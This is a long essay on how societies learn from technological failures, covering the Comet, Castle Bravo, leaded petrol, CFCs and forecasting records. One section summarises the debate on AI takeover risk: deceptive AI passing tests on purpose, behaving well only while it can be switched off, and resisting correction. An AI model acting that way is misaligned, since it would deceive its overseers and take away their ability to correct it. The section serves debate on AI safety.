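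Flying has become far safer since then. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), estimated the worldwide risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77, one per 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Learning from crashes was only one reason, since engines, radar and weather forecasts improved too. The industry also learned from failures that killed nobody. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made nearly the same mistake and escaped, but only that airline heard about it. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system for reporting such near misses. NASA ran it so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to their regulator.

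Even the aviation industry has repeated its mistake of spring 1954. Boeing's 737 MAX stayed in service after one crashed in October 2018, although investigators already suspected an automatic control system. A second crashed less than five months later.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (million tons of TNT equivalent), while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

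The usual explanation concerns lithium. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion heats and compresses a second fuel until its nuclei fuse. Bravo's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium fuses most easily with tritium, a still heavier form, and the bomb made its own tritium as it exploded, because a neutron that strikes lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium. Only about 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as inert. But a fast neutron can split that too:

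lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

This reaction supplies extra tritium, and the slower neutron can then make more from lithium-6. Many books repeat the story that the designers left the reaction out and so predicted only half the yield. *The Black Hole Case*, a law article about the risks of particle colliders, also traces the error to lithium-7 and uses it as an example of incomplete modelling.

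In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) reject the explanation that Bravo's unexpectedly large yield came from an overlooked reaction in lithium-7. Physicists did know little about the reaction, and a paper dated the day of the test put the probability of one form of it at about a seventh of the modern value. But when scientists at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, simulated Bravo with modern software, lithium-7 added little to the yield. The rival Livermore laboratory got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error about how materials behave under extreme pressure, but say the cause may never be known. Outsiders can't check the simulations because the software is secret, though a laboratory trying to protect its reputation would be unlikely to give up a neat explanation without having another to offer.

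The high yield was less surprising than popular accounts suggest. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Department, found that the designers had also calculated a maximum possible yield, which allowed for 15 megatons. The scientist in charge of the test used an even higher limit to decide how far away aircraft should stay, which may have saved lives.

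Nobody protected the islanders in the same way. The forecasters assumed that little of the debris carried into the stratosphere would fall nearby. But the bomb stood on a coral reef, so the explosion lifted pulverised coral into the cloud, and the heavier radioactive particles fell on inhabited atolls within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the fallout would have reached the islands even at the predicted yield. By their figures, anyone who stayed on Rongelap, 125 miles away, would have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo, enough to cause radiation sickness.

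American ships and aircraft evacuated 236 islanders and 28 servicemen, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), but the people of Rongelap waited two days to be evacuated. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, 14 miles outside the zone the US Navy had closed to shipping. Its 23 crewmen fell ill, and one died in September. The same source reports a later estimate by the US National Cancer Institute that fallout from American tests might account for 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

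The government had tried to keep the test secret, but the boat's return to port made that impossible. At the end of March Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed a shift in the wind. The task force that ran the test told Washington that its wind forecast had been nearly right, but the public kept hearing the wrong explanation for decades. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear testing, and the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations. American military chiefs rejected a halt within weeks, but the protests helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Bravo changed where governments tested bombs, even though physicists still disagree about what went wrong inside it.

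### The atmosphere calculation

Some failures would leave nobody to investigate them. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb heated some air enough to start fusion, the energy released might heat the surrounding air, and the reaction could spread around the planet.

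Fusion can spread through the air only if it heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Very hot air loses heat as radiation, most of which passes through the cooler air around it without heating it. The physicists compared the rates of heating and heat loss over a range of temperatures, giving every uncertain quantity its most dangerous plausible value. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fused almost every time they collided with enough energy.

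Even so, losses exceeded gains. In the version they wrote up in 1946, the smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material completely to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature. The first test device, exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

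Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists had ruled out the danger before the Trinity test, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it. The 1946 paper is a little more cautious and recommends further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Later calculations reached the same answer with more confidence.

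This prediction succeeded where Bravo's failed because the physicists needed to know only that one thing could not happen in the air. Large errors were acceptable as long as all of them were on the safe side. Bravo's designers had to estimate the most likely yield of a new and complicated machine, and they got it wrong. The actual yield stayed below their upper limit, but the fallout forecast had no comparable margin.

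A safety calculation can still contain a mistake, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A second, independent argument reduces that possibility, so it can be more useful than making the first calculation more precise. Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that the bomb scientists got one major thermonuclear calculation right and one wrong, and that this record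 was too poor to stake humanity's future on.

### Accidents in complex systems

Engineers could remove the Comet's one fatal weakness. But the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresees, and "tightly coupled", so one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they come from the nature of the system.

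Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on the backup lines closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open. An indicator light went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. Another instrument made the system look too full, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

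Each of these faults was minor by itself. Perrow thought that adding safety devices may not help, because every device adds complexity and can itself fail. He also thought that such a plant makes conflicting demands on its operators, who must improvise because the system is complex but follow orders exactly because it is tightly coupled. He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought that airliners and chemical plants were worth keeping and improving.

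The history of that valve weakens the claim that nobody could have prevented the accident. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling before they realised what was wrong. That incident did no harm, and engineers at the company that built both reactors understood it well and urged the company to warn its other customers. But the company had sent no clear warning by March 1979, and the people who needed to know about the incident never heard of it.

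Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, took the opposite approach to Perrow and studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They found that on American aircraft carriers even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. Whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, and officers rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's aircraft elsewhere until they found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation.

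These studies show that people can run complex, tightly coupled systems well for years, but not that such systems will never fail badly. The navy had lost many aircraft and crews while learning to operate carriers. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear. Because of faulty wiring, the resulting alert set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan found many such episodes and thought Perrow's theory explained them better, although no accidental war had happened.

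### When the first failure may be the last

The most pessimistic argument about AI is that developers will face a failure they cannot survive, without a theory good enough to rule it out beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, set it out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has roughly five premises:

1. Companies will build AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything, including planning and research.
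2. Developers can't choose or check the aims of such an AI directly, because training produces a system whose workings they do not understand.
3. Tests on weaker AI will not settle how a stronger one behaves once it has the power to overcome human control.
4. Engineers working under new conditions, on something they poorly understand, nearly always get something important wrong the first time.
5. An AI that is able to take control and has the wrong aims would prevent people from correcting it, and everyone would die.

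If all five are true, developers cannot learn from the decisive failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. Ord and colleagues recount that NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, though NASA could at least build another spacecraft.

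The Comet prototype is good evidence for the third premise. It passed its fatigue test because it differed from the aircraft in service in a way nobody had recognised as important. An AI's behaviour in testing could be even more misleading, since it might behave well only while people can switch it off. The fourth premise is weaker as a general rule, because the Trinity bomb worked the first time and the atmosphere did not ignite. But the physicists had a reliable theory of nuclear forces, and AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a trained model will do.

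The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that a capable AI need not become uncontrollable. They distinguish an AI's intelligence from its power, which comes largely from the people and institutions that use it. They expect organisations to extend an AI's authority slowly, so one that misreads instructions will fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. They add that people can limit an AI's access, monitor it and shut it down even if its aims are not exactly right. This directly rejects the fifth premise. It also makes the third less important, because on their account there is no single moment when all earlier tests stop being useful.

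Narayanan and Kapoor's reply depends on people being patient. The Comet's operators returned it to service before they knew why it had crashed, and companies competing over AI may extend its authority just as hastily. The reply also works better for an error-prone AI than for a deceptive one, which could pass the minor tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce.

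Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the practice of training models on human ratings, accepts much more of the argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), an answer to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's case, Christiano agrees that developers might not survive a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI. He denies the third premise, at least in its strong form, that earlier failures teach developers little. Researchers can provoke deception in weaker models and test remedies, and he expects AI to improve gradually enough for many of those lessons to carry over. Developers can also study some real cases of misbehaviour that they caught in AI models in 2025 and 2026.

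How much this improves safety depends on how closely the failures of weaker models resemble those of stronger ones, which nobody has yet been able to measure. Christiano is not especially reassured, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent.

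## Harmful side effects: unknown, miscalculated or ignored

The Comet and Castle Bravo went wrong in seconds, but the wider damage from two products developed under the American engineer Thomas Midgley took decades to measure. Leaded petrol put poisonous lead into the air of cities all over the world. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), developed as safe gases for refrigerators, thinned the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists warned about the lead before motorists could buy leaded petrol, whereas nobody suspected CFCs for more than forty years, so it is misleading to describe both as accidents, as people often do.

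### Merton's five sources

Robert Merton, the sociologist who also studied serendipity, set out in a 1936 essay why deliberate actions have effects that nobody expected. Merton named five sources:

1. Ignorance: people lack the relevant knowledge, either because nobody has it or because getting it would take longer than they can wait.
2. Error: they misread the situation, or assume that what worked before will work again.
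3. The "imperious immediacy of interest": they want one result so badly that they don't consider the others.
4. Basic values: they act out of duty and don't weigh the results. Merton's example was the Protestant belief in hard work and thrift, which made believers rich and so weakened their self-denial.
5. Self-defeating prediction: a public forecast changes what people do, so it doesn't come true. Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent it.

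A harm is unknown if nobody could have found it with the knowledge and instruments of the time. It is miscalculated if somebody considered it but got its size or likelihood wrong. It is ignored if people heard a warning but gave more weight to profit, progress or a national need, which Merton's third and fourth sources help to explain. A foreseen harm is by definition anticipated, but it can still be unintended. For example, nobody at General Motors wanted to poison children. The categories overlap, because a company can stay ignorant of a harm by not paying for a test.

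### Why lead went into petrol

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air and a spark lights it. As the flame crosses the cylinder, it compresses and heats the gas ahead of it. If that gas gets hot enough, it explodes before the flame arrives. The explosion makes a knocking sound and can damage the engine.

Knock prevented engineers from raising the compression, which would have got more work out of each gallon. In an idealised engine, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes work is

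efficiency = 1 − 1/r^0.4

where r is the largest volume of the cylinder divided by the smallest. Raising r from 4 to 8 lifts the efficiency from 43 to 56 per cent. Real engines did far worse. In the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, put the figure for ordinary driving at about 5 per cent.

The early explosion builds up through a chain reaction in which reactive fragments of molecules attack the fuel and produce more fragments. Tetraethyl lead, a lead atom bonded to four small hydrocarbon groups, breaks down in the hot cylinder and forms a mist of lead oxide. The mist removes many of the fragments, which slows the chain reaction enough for the flame to reach the remaining fuel before it explodes.

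Midgley's team found tetraethyl lead through a deliberate search. They had been testing anti-knock substances since 1916, and tried it on 9 December 1921. Two to four grams would treat a gallon of petrol, at a cost of about a penny. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports Midgley's estimate that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make about $36 million a year.

### The warnings

*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service about leaded petrol in October 1922, four months before it went on sale. He wrote that the fuel might be "a serious menace to the public health" and that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but another objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry's data. When the Surgeon General, who heads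 the service, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger, Midgley answered that there were no experimental data but that the average street would probably be free of lead.

Concentrated tetraethyl lead is much more dangerous than petrol treated with it. It passes easily through the skin and reaches the brain. Workers at some plants had to open the reaction vessels between stages and push half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots. In late October 1924, at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, five of the 49 workers died within days and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Workers at a DuPont plant snatched at imaginary insects so often that colleagues called the plant the House of the Butterflies. One speaker at the 1925 conference put the total deaths at 11 to 15, while Kovarik's figures for the three companies' plants add up to at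 least 19.

Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the liquid in front of reporters to show that it was safe. About a year earlier, he had gone to Florida to recover from lead poisoning. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell it, suspended sales in the spring of 1925.

The Surgeon General called the conference for 20 May. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make petrol go perhaps 50 per cent further, and argued that only proven facts could justify giving it up. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, calculated that a person in a busy street might breathe in half a milligram of lead a day, half the amount that would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard worked out that treating all American petrol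 would release 50,000 tons of lead a year. He was not certain this would poison anyone, but thought the companies should first have to prove it would not.

Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial disease, pointed out that an employer can control conditions in a factory but nobody can control them across a whole country. She also described how Britain dealt with a poisonous varnish on its warplanes during the First World War. After 12 workers died, chemists found a substitute, even though the country badly needed the aircraft.

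Many health officials disagreed, and they had some evidence. Petrol stations had been selling leaded petrol for two years, and surveys of their workers in several cities had found nobody with lead poisoning. But as Hamilton noted, lead accumulates slowly and rarely produces striking symptoms, so two years was too short a test.

The Surgeon General had no legal power to ban the fuel. A committee of experts examined 252 men, including drivers, garage workers and workers in dusty lead trades, and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban if proper regulations controlled the fuel's sale and use. The committee also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked Congress to pay for further studies, but Congress never did.

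### Who controlled the research

In 1923 General Motors began paying the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust from leaded petrol. A year later the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation the right to approve the results before publication. The bureau reported that the danger to the public seemed remote, and Alice Hamilton and others criticised its methods.

After 1926, most research on the hazards of leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, a physiologist in Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical director. He had promised the conference that the company would stop selling leaded petrol immediately if anyone showed an actual hazard. But for about forty years, he and the companies had great influence over what counted as showing a hazard. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and that the body can cope with it below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood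 for adults.

A problem with this argument was already visible at the conference. Kehoe reported finding lead in all ten men he tested from Columbus, Ohio, where Ethyl had never sold its fuel, and he treated them as a normal comparison group. But Aub, using a different method, had found no lead in the bodily waste of ordinary people. Kehoe's comparison animals had also absorbed lead, because assistants had moved them into a room that held old cans of the additive.

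In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed how misleading such comparisons could be. While measuring lead in meteorites to find the age of the Earth, he had discovered that ordinary laboratories, clothes and even hair were contaminated with lead. Kehoe had mistaken common lead levels for natural ones. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates that leaded petrol at its peak raised the lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level.

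The paediatrician Herbert Needleman supplied the missing evidence about children. His team collected baby teeth, which keep a record of past lead exposure, from about 2,500 schoolchildren. In 1979 they reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on tests and in class, even after allowing for differences such as family background. Other factors might have explained part of this correlation, but researchers in other countries got similar results. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data, but two official inquiries upheld the work.

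### The alternatives

Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available that could prevent knock economically. This was untrue, unless "economically" is given heavy emphasis. Blending petrol with 10 to 20 per cent ethyl alcohol also prevented knock, and drivers in many countries used such blends. Benzene worked too, and Standard Oil itself sold a benzene blend. In a private memo of 1922, Midgley had called alcohol the fuel of the future.

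Kovarik argues that the companies chose lead because it was more profitable. That is probably right, but the alternatives had drawbacks. Americans were using about 15 billion gallons of petrol a year, so a blend with 10 per cent alcohol would have needed 1.5 billion gallons of it, far more than distillers then made. Benzene, another alternative, causes leukaemia. Lead also saved oil, which many experts expected to run out. The companies could have combined better refining with some alcohol and lower compression, but motorists would have paid more or driven less powerful cars.

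### The phase-out

The first large reduction in lead came partly from efforts to control other pollutants. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90 per cent cut in several of them from car exhaust. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, wanted to use catalytic converters, but lead destroys their platinum surfaces. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also set limits on lead to protect health. Ethyl sued and won, but a larger panel of judges reversed the decision in 1976. They held that the agency could act to prevent harm without first proving that it had occurred, which is close to what Aub had asked for in 1925.

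By 1986 American refiners had cut the lead in petrol by more than 98 per cent. The average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 in 1996, the year the United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles. Less old lead paint and less lead in food tins also helped.

In 2002 drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) then led a partnership of governments, campaigners and oil companies to end its use. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using it by 2006. In 2010 Innospec, the last company making the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. UNEP quotes an estimate that the bans save 1.2 million lives a year. The estimate depends heavily on modelling,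 but even a much lower figure would make leaded petrol one of the worst pollution disasters in history.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Midgley's team developed a substitute, CFC-12, whose molecule is a carbon atom bonded to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists and used it to blow out a candle, which showed that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. This demonstration was much fairer than the one with lead, because CFC-12 is nearly harmless to breathe. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, air conditioners and foam as well.

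Their great advantage was that they hardly react with anything, but this also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroyed them. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, and wrote that such small amounts posed no conceivable hazard. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gas would eventually go. Molina and Rowland (1974), in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, concluded that it would drift up for decades until it reached the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break it apart and release chlorine atoms:

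- CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl
- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The last two reactions together turn an ozone molecule (O₃) and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine comes out unchanged and can react again. One chlorine atom destroys an estimated 10,000 ozone molecules this way before something removes it, according to teaching notes from Columbia University.

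Manufacturers answered that this was only a theory. DuPont, by then the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop if reputable evidence showed a hazard, much as Kehoe had promised fifty years earlier. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

In May 1985 three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third in springtime. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical but had not predicted this hole. Their cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica. Researchers later found that reactions on the surface of polar clouds turn chlorine into more active forms, and that in spring it follows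 a different cycle:

- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
- Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂
- 2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the treaty, so that industrial countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

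The results can be measured in the atmosphere. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole appeared. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The decline in these substances is stronger evidence of recovery than the small hole of 2025, because the weather changes the hole's size from year to year. Forecasts of far greater ozone loss by mid-century now look like Merton's self-defeating predictions, because governments acted on them.

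The correction had its own side effect, because many firms replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

### Comparing the delays

The feedback delay is the time between introducing a technology and learning that something about it is wrong. The correction delay is the time between learning this and ending the cause. Both delays depend on whether a good scientific warning counts as learning or only a measured harm does, so the table gives the delays under both definitions.

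| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 1923 | about 1930 |
| First specific warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| Wider harm measured | 1979, in children | 1985, in the ozone layer |
| Ended worldwide, apart from minor uses | 2021 | 2010 |
| Feedback delay, to the warning | none | 44 years |
| Feedback delay, to the measured harm | 56 years | 55 years |
| Correction delay, from the warning | 99 years | 36 years |
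| Correction delay, from the measured harm | 42 years | 25 years |

The feedback delays are almost the same when measured to the first proof of wider harm. Correction took longer for lead on either count, partly because of when the warning came. No American agency had the power to ban leaded petrol in 1925, and the first lasting national restrictions on both products came in the 1970s, when environmental law was new and strong. The 99-year figure therefore exaggerates how much harder lead was to remove.

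Substitutes for lead existed from the beginning, so a lack of them can't explain the rest. But Ethyl's business was lead, and other companies would have sold the alcohol or the better-refined petrol. CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's business, and it could hope to sell their replacements. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont had also made tetraethyl lead and had fought the limits on it in court, so its different behaviour over CFCs probably had more to do with its interests than with a better conscience.

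Measurement made a large difference too. Publicly funded scientists had been recording ozone for decades with instruments that the manufacturers did not control, and anyone could understand a map of the hole. Lead, by contrast, lowered many children's abilities slightly, and no parent or doctor could see which child it had affected. By the time researchers looked for an unexposed group for comparison, almost none remained.

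Tetraethyl lead and ozone-depleting chemicals each had few producers worldwide, which should have made both easy to regulate. The Montreal Protocol used this advantage by controlling the production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals. No treaty did the same for tetraethyl lead, so each government had to persuade its own refineries to change, and the last producer kept looking for countries that would still buy. Governments also had a stronger reason to cooperate over ozone, because a country can clean its own air of lead without its neighbours' help but can't repair the ozone layer alone.

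### Were they accidents?

Plenty of people knew that leaded petrol was dangerous, although an official at UNEP called it a huge mistake "even if people may not have known it at the time". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from April 1925 in which Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

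But the critics worried mainly about garage workers and adults in busy streets, and did not foresee small losses of intelligence in children. The 1926 committee made an understandable error in judging a slow poison by a short study, and it said openly that the study was too short. The failure to do the research it asked for is harder to excuse. Leaded petrol does not fit the Collingridge dilemma well, since people knew a good deal about the danger while the fuel was still easy to abandon.

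The word "accident" fits CFCs much better, at least until 1974. In 1930 chemists did not know that chlorine could destroy ozone in a repeating cycle, and they had no instrument sensitive enough to detect CFCs in the open air. No reasonable safety test would have revealed the problem. After 1974 the manufacturers and their customers were taking a risk that scientists had described in print. They did not know how large the risk was, and some doubt was reasonable, but they chose to continue.

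## Unplanned uses and the record of technology forecasts

The makers of leaded petrol and CFCs knew what customers would do with their products but misjudged the side effects. Inventors can also misjudge how people will use their inventions. The usual examples are Thomas Edison's phonograph, which people bought for music instead of office dictation, and the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet that people used heavily for email. The designers had thought of both uses but expected them to matter less than they did.

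### The phonograph

Edison built the first phonograph in 1877. A speaker's voice made a plate vibrate, and a point attached to the plate pressed a groove into tinfoil. When the point ran along the groove again, the plate repeated the sound. *The Phonograph and its Future*, Edison's 1878 article in the *North American Review*, predicted how people would use the machine. He expected its "main utility" to be letter-writing and other dictation, and he was designing the standard machine for that purpose. A businessman would speak a letter onto a sheet of foil and post the sheet. Edison also predicted recorded books, lessons in speaking, music, recordings of dying relatives' last words, talking dolls, and clocks that would tell a lover to go home at ten.

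Many people know these ideas from a numbered list of ten uses, which History of Information's *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph* reprints. Music is fourth on that list. Edison's article does not number the uses, but it discusses music after letters, dictation, books and teaching. Edison was sure that people would use the phonograph a good deal for music, and he expected copies of a recording to reproduce the voice of the soprano Adelina Patti. Historical Voices' *Introduction to Early Voices* therefore goes too far in saying that the major manufacturers did not anticipate public entertainment.

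The early office phonographs worked badly and sold in small numbers, according to Office Museum's *Antique Dictating Machines*. Edison returned with a better machine in 1888 and announced in *The Perfected Phonograph* that the predictions of ten years earlier were "now verified". Companies marketed the new phonographs for dictation too. In November 1889 Louis Glass, who managed the company that supplied them around San Francisco, put a coin-operated one in a saloon, and other local companies soon found that people would pay to listen. An 1892 issue of *The Phonogram*, the phonograph companies' own journal, includes both advertisements for records of bands, banjos and vocalists and an article called "Dictators and Dictation". Dictating machines continued to sell for decades, but recorded music became a far bigger business.

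Edison's ranking of the phonograph's uses affected its design. In 1878 he admitted that the machine lost some of the quality of a voice, but he called this "non-essential" in practice, which is true of a business letter but not of a song.

### Email on the ARPANET

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, began the ARPANET in 1969. Computers were expensive, and ARPA wanted researchers at one site to be able to use machines and programs at another. It also wanted to test packet switching, in which computers cut a message into small blocks, send them separately and put them back together at the other end. By May 1973 the network linked more than 40 computer systems at over 30 sites.

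Email began on large computers that many people shared through separate terminals. By the late 1960s most of these systems had a mailbox program for leaving messages, as *The Computer as a Communication Device* (2019) explains, but the messages could not leave the machine. BBN, the company that ran the network for ARPA, gave other sites a free operating system called Tenex, so many of them came to use it. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at BBN, joined Tenex's mailbox program to an experimental program for copying files between computers. Users could then send a message to a mailbox on a distant machine by putting an @ sign between the recipient's name and the machine's. In 1972, according to *The Origins of E-mail*, Abhay Bhushan added mail commands to the network's standard method for transferring files, which let different kinds of computer exchange messages.

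Email soon made up most of the network's traffic. The usual figure is 75 per cent by 1973, which *Digital Media Sharing and Everyday Life* takes from a popular history published in 1996. The evidence is thin. Stephen Lukasik, who directed ARPA at the time, told Gizmodo in 2015 that he had commissioned a study from the research organisation MITRE, which found that email made up roughly 75 per cent of packets. But Lukasik has also dated that study to 1974. In *questions on arpanet*, Crocker (2004) answered a researcher who had found only traffic statistics that did not separate out email. The figure is probably about right, since Lukasik ordered the study and remembered it, but the exact number and year are uncertain.

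Email's growth was unplanned in the sense that nobody had built the network for email, but Lukasik, a senior official, also helped to make it popular by urging ARPA's staff to use it.

At least one of ARPA's planners considered email, although some histories say that none did. The Computer History Museum's *Email Bibliographic Timeline* (2022) lists email as one rationale offered for the network in October 1967, two years before the network existed. In a paper from that month, Larry Roberts, who planned the network, included a message service among the possible benefits but did not think it an important reason to connect scientific computers. Like Edison, Roberts foresaw the use and ranked it low. Graphics chips are a better example of an unplanned use, because engineers designed them for video games and researchers later used them to train neural networks.

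### Scoring old forecasts

People remember the cases of Edison and Roberts because the outcomes were surprising. Researchers have collected old forecasts and checked them to find out how well people foresee technology in general.

The best-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed one hundred innovations that were "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as right if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. About 45 of the hundred met that standard. The experts rated business computers and direct satellite broadcasting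 highly, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining poorly.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that the book also lists innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought "less likely". They gave the items on this second list odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, so they must have put the probability of each item on the main list above 83 per cent. On that reading they were very overconfident.

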